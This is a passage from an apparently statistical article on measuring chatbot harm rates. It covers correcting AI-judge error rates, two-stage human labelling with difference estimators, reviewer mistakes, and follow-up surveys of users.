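In simulations with 1,000 judged items, 200 human-checked ones and a much worse judge, intervals around the corrected estimate contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected estimate almost never did.

For rare harms, nearly all the added uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity. Suppose the operator tests the judge on 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, then has it label the entire log. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.50 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for a rate of 1%. The judge would be expected to wrongly flag about 5 of the 500 harmless test conversations. If by chance it flags 3, the corrected rate is 1.4%, and if it flags 8, the corrected rate is 0.3%.

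*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, with limits on how bad the judge can be. These limits have to be very tight to help with rare harms. Even if the operator knew that the sensitivity was 90% and the specificity was between 98.5% and 99.5%, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

### Error rates borrowed from other conversations

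The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the log as on the test conversations. Reviewed user reports are therefore a bad test set, even though they contain plenty of harmful examples. Conversations that users reported and reviewers cleared may look worse than ordinary harmless ones, so the judge would wrongly flag more of them. If its specificity were 95% on these conversations and 99% on the log, the corrected harm rate would be −3.7%.

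*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews, which GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. A test on 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The study allowed for chance error in both rates and acknowledges assuming that they were constant across all the pairs. The 3 false positives among 94 pairs give an exact interval of about 0.7% to 9% for the false-positive rate, so a test of that size could not support an estimate of a 1% harm rate.

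Comparisons between AI models are especially easy to get wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the effect of using one set of judge error rates for two models. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judges were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's. Using the same error rates for both produced a confident estimate that ranked the more accurate model below the other. A much smaller difference in error rates can distort estimates of harm. If two models both have a harm rate of 1%, but the judge's specificity is 99% for the first and 98.5% for the second, applying the first model's error rates to the second gives an estimated harm rate of about 1.6% for the second.

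Dobi and colleagues avoid borrowing error rates by having people check a random part of each day's sample, drawn with the same probabilities as the rest. They publish the uncorrected rate unless false positives become significant, which as a rule of thumb means a false-positive rate above a tenth of the measured rate. In the example here, the false-positive rate is more than half the measured rate. They also report that most false positives at Pinterest are borderline material, so an inflated figure may still reflect something users would rather not see.

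### Two-stage labelling

Once people have labelled a random part of the audit, the operator can treat the judge's verdicts as predictions and use the difference estimator, and no longer needs to estimate sensitivity and specificity. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes this as a two-stage design in which the judge labels a large random sample and people label a random part of it. The investigator sets the chance of a human label, so the estimate is valid even if the judge is poor.

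Suppose the judge labels 100,000 randomly drawn conversations and flags 1.89%. People label 6,000 of them and find that 1.05% are harmful, while the judge flagged 2.00% of the same 6,000. With the scaling factor λ from the earlier section, which is about 0.48 for this judge, the estimate is

1.05% + 0.48 × (1.89% − 2.00%) = 1.00%.

The next table shows why this is better than the sensitivity and specificity correction. Its figures are for a case where people label 10,000 randomly drawn conversations and the judge labels the whole log.

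| Use of the judge | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.100 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.116 |
| Difference estimator, unscaled | 0.104 |
| Difference estimator, scaled by λ | 0.076 |

The correction is worse here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone were more precise than the correction for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison of chatbots. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the difference estimator always has a smaller variance than the correction in large samples. The correction is still useful when the human labels come from a set with a different harm rate, which would bias the difference estimator, but only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

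Kim's variance formula also shows how many human labels the operator needs. To match an audit of n* human labels when the judge labels n₁ conversations, people must label

n₂ = n₁(1 − R²) / (n₁/n* − R²),

where R² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Here R² is 0.42, so 100,000 judge labels and about 6,000 human labels are as precise as 10,000 human labels alone. Adding more judge labels hardly helps, because the number of human labels cannot fall below (1 − R²)n*, or about 5,800.

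Choosing the human sample by the judge's verdict helps much more. Of the 100,000 conversations, the judge flags 1,890, and nearly half of these are harmful. In theory, human labels for about 400 flagged and 1,350 unflagged conversations would match the precision of the 10,000-label audit. But the unflagged sample would contain only one or two missed harms on average. In a quarter of audits it would contain none, and the computed standard error would be far too small. If reviewers instead labeled 6,000 unflagged conversations, along with the 400 flagged ones, they would find about six missed harms, and the standard error would be 0.065 percentage points.

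All these calculations treat human labels as correct. If reviewers miss a tenth of harms and wrongly mark 1 in 500 harmless conversations as harmful, they will report a rate of 1.1% when the true rate is 1%. A second reviewer can check every conversation the first marked as harmful, which takes little time because there are few of them. Finding missed harms requires a second reading of a random sample of the conversations the first reviewer cleared.

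### Harm that the transcript does not show

If a chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong dose and the conversation ends there, the transcript does not show whether the user took the dose, checked with a pharmacist or ended up in hospital. Cha adds that harm can emerge from a user's history with a personalised system, which a single conversation may not show. A better judge or a second reviewer cannot recover information that is missing from the conversation.

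When harm happens after a conversation, a user report may contain more information than the audit, because the user can describe what happened. But to estimate how often conversations lead to such harm, the operator has to ask a random sample of users. It can draw conversations as it would for any audit, contact the users some weeks later, and ask what they did and what happened.

Many users will not reply when the operator contacts them. Suppose it contacts the users of 10,000 randomly drawn conversations, 1% of which led to harm. If 30% of unharmed users reply but only 15% of harmed users do, the harm rate among the replies is 0.5%. If unharmed users still reply at 30% but 60% of harmed users reply because they want someone to listen, the rate is 2%. The doubly robust estimator can adjust for recorded differences between users who reply and users who don't, treating a reply as it would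 a readable conversation. Its features can include the reviewer's verdict on the transcript and whether the user had reported the conversation, because the operator knows both for everyone it contacted. But it still assumes that harmed and unharmed users with the same features are equally likely to reply.

A second round of interviews can make the estimate less dependent on that assumption. In the first case, about 7,000 users do not reply. The operator picks 700 of them at random and tries much harder to get an answer, by phoning or paying them. If all 700 answer, each represents ten of the users who did not reply, and the estimate is unbiased without a model of who replies, though its standard error is about 0.3 points. If only 70% of the 700 answer, about 21% of the original sample is still unaccounted for, compared with 70% after the first round.

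Interviews have drawbacks too. Cha warns that efforts to learn what individual users find harmful can create extra work for marginalised groups and reduce their privacy. An interview also cannot establish that the chatbot caused what followed, since someone who stopped taking medication after a conversation might have stopped anyway. Interviews may also miss the most severe harms, because a user who has died cannot reply. Counting those cases requires medical or death records.
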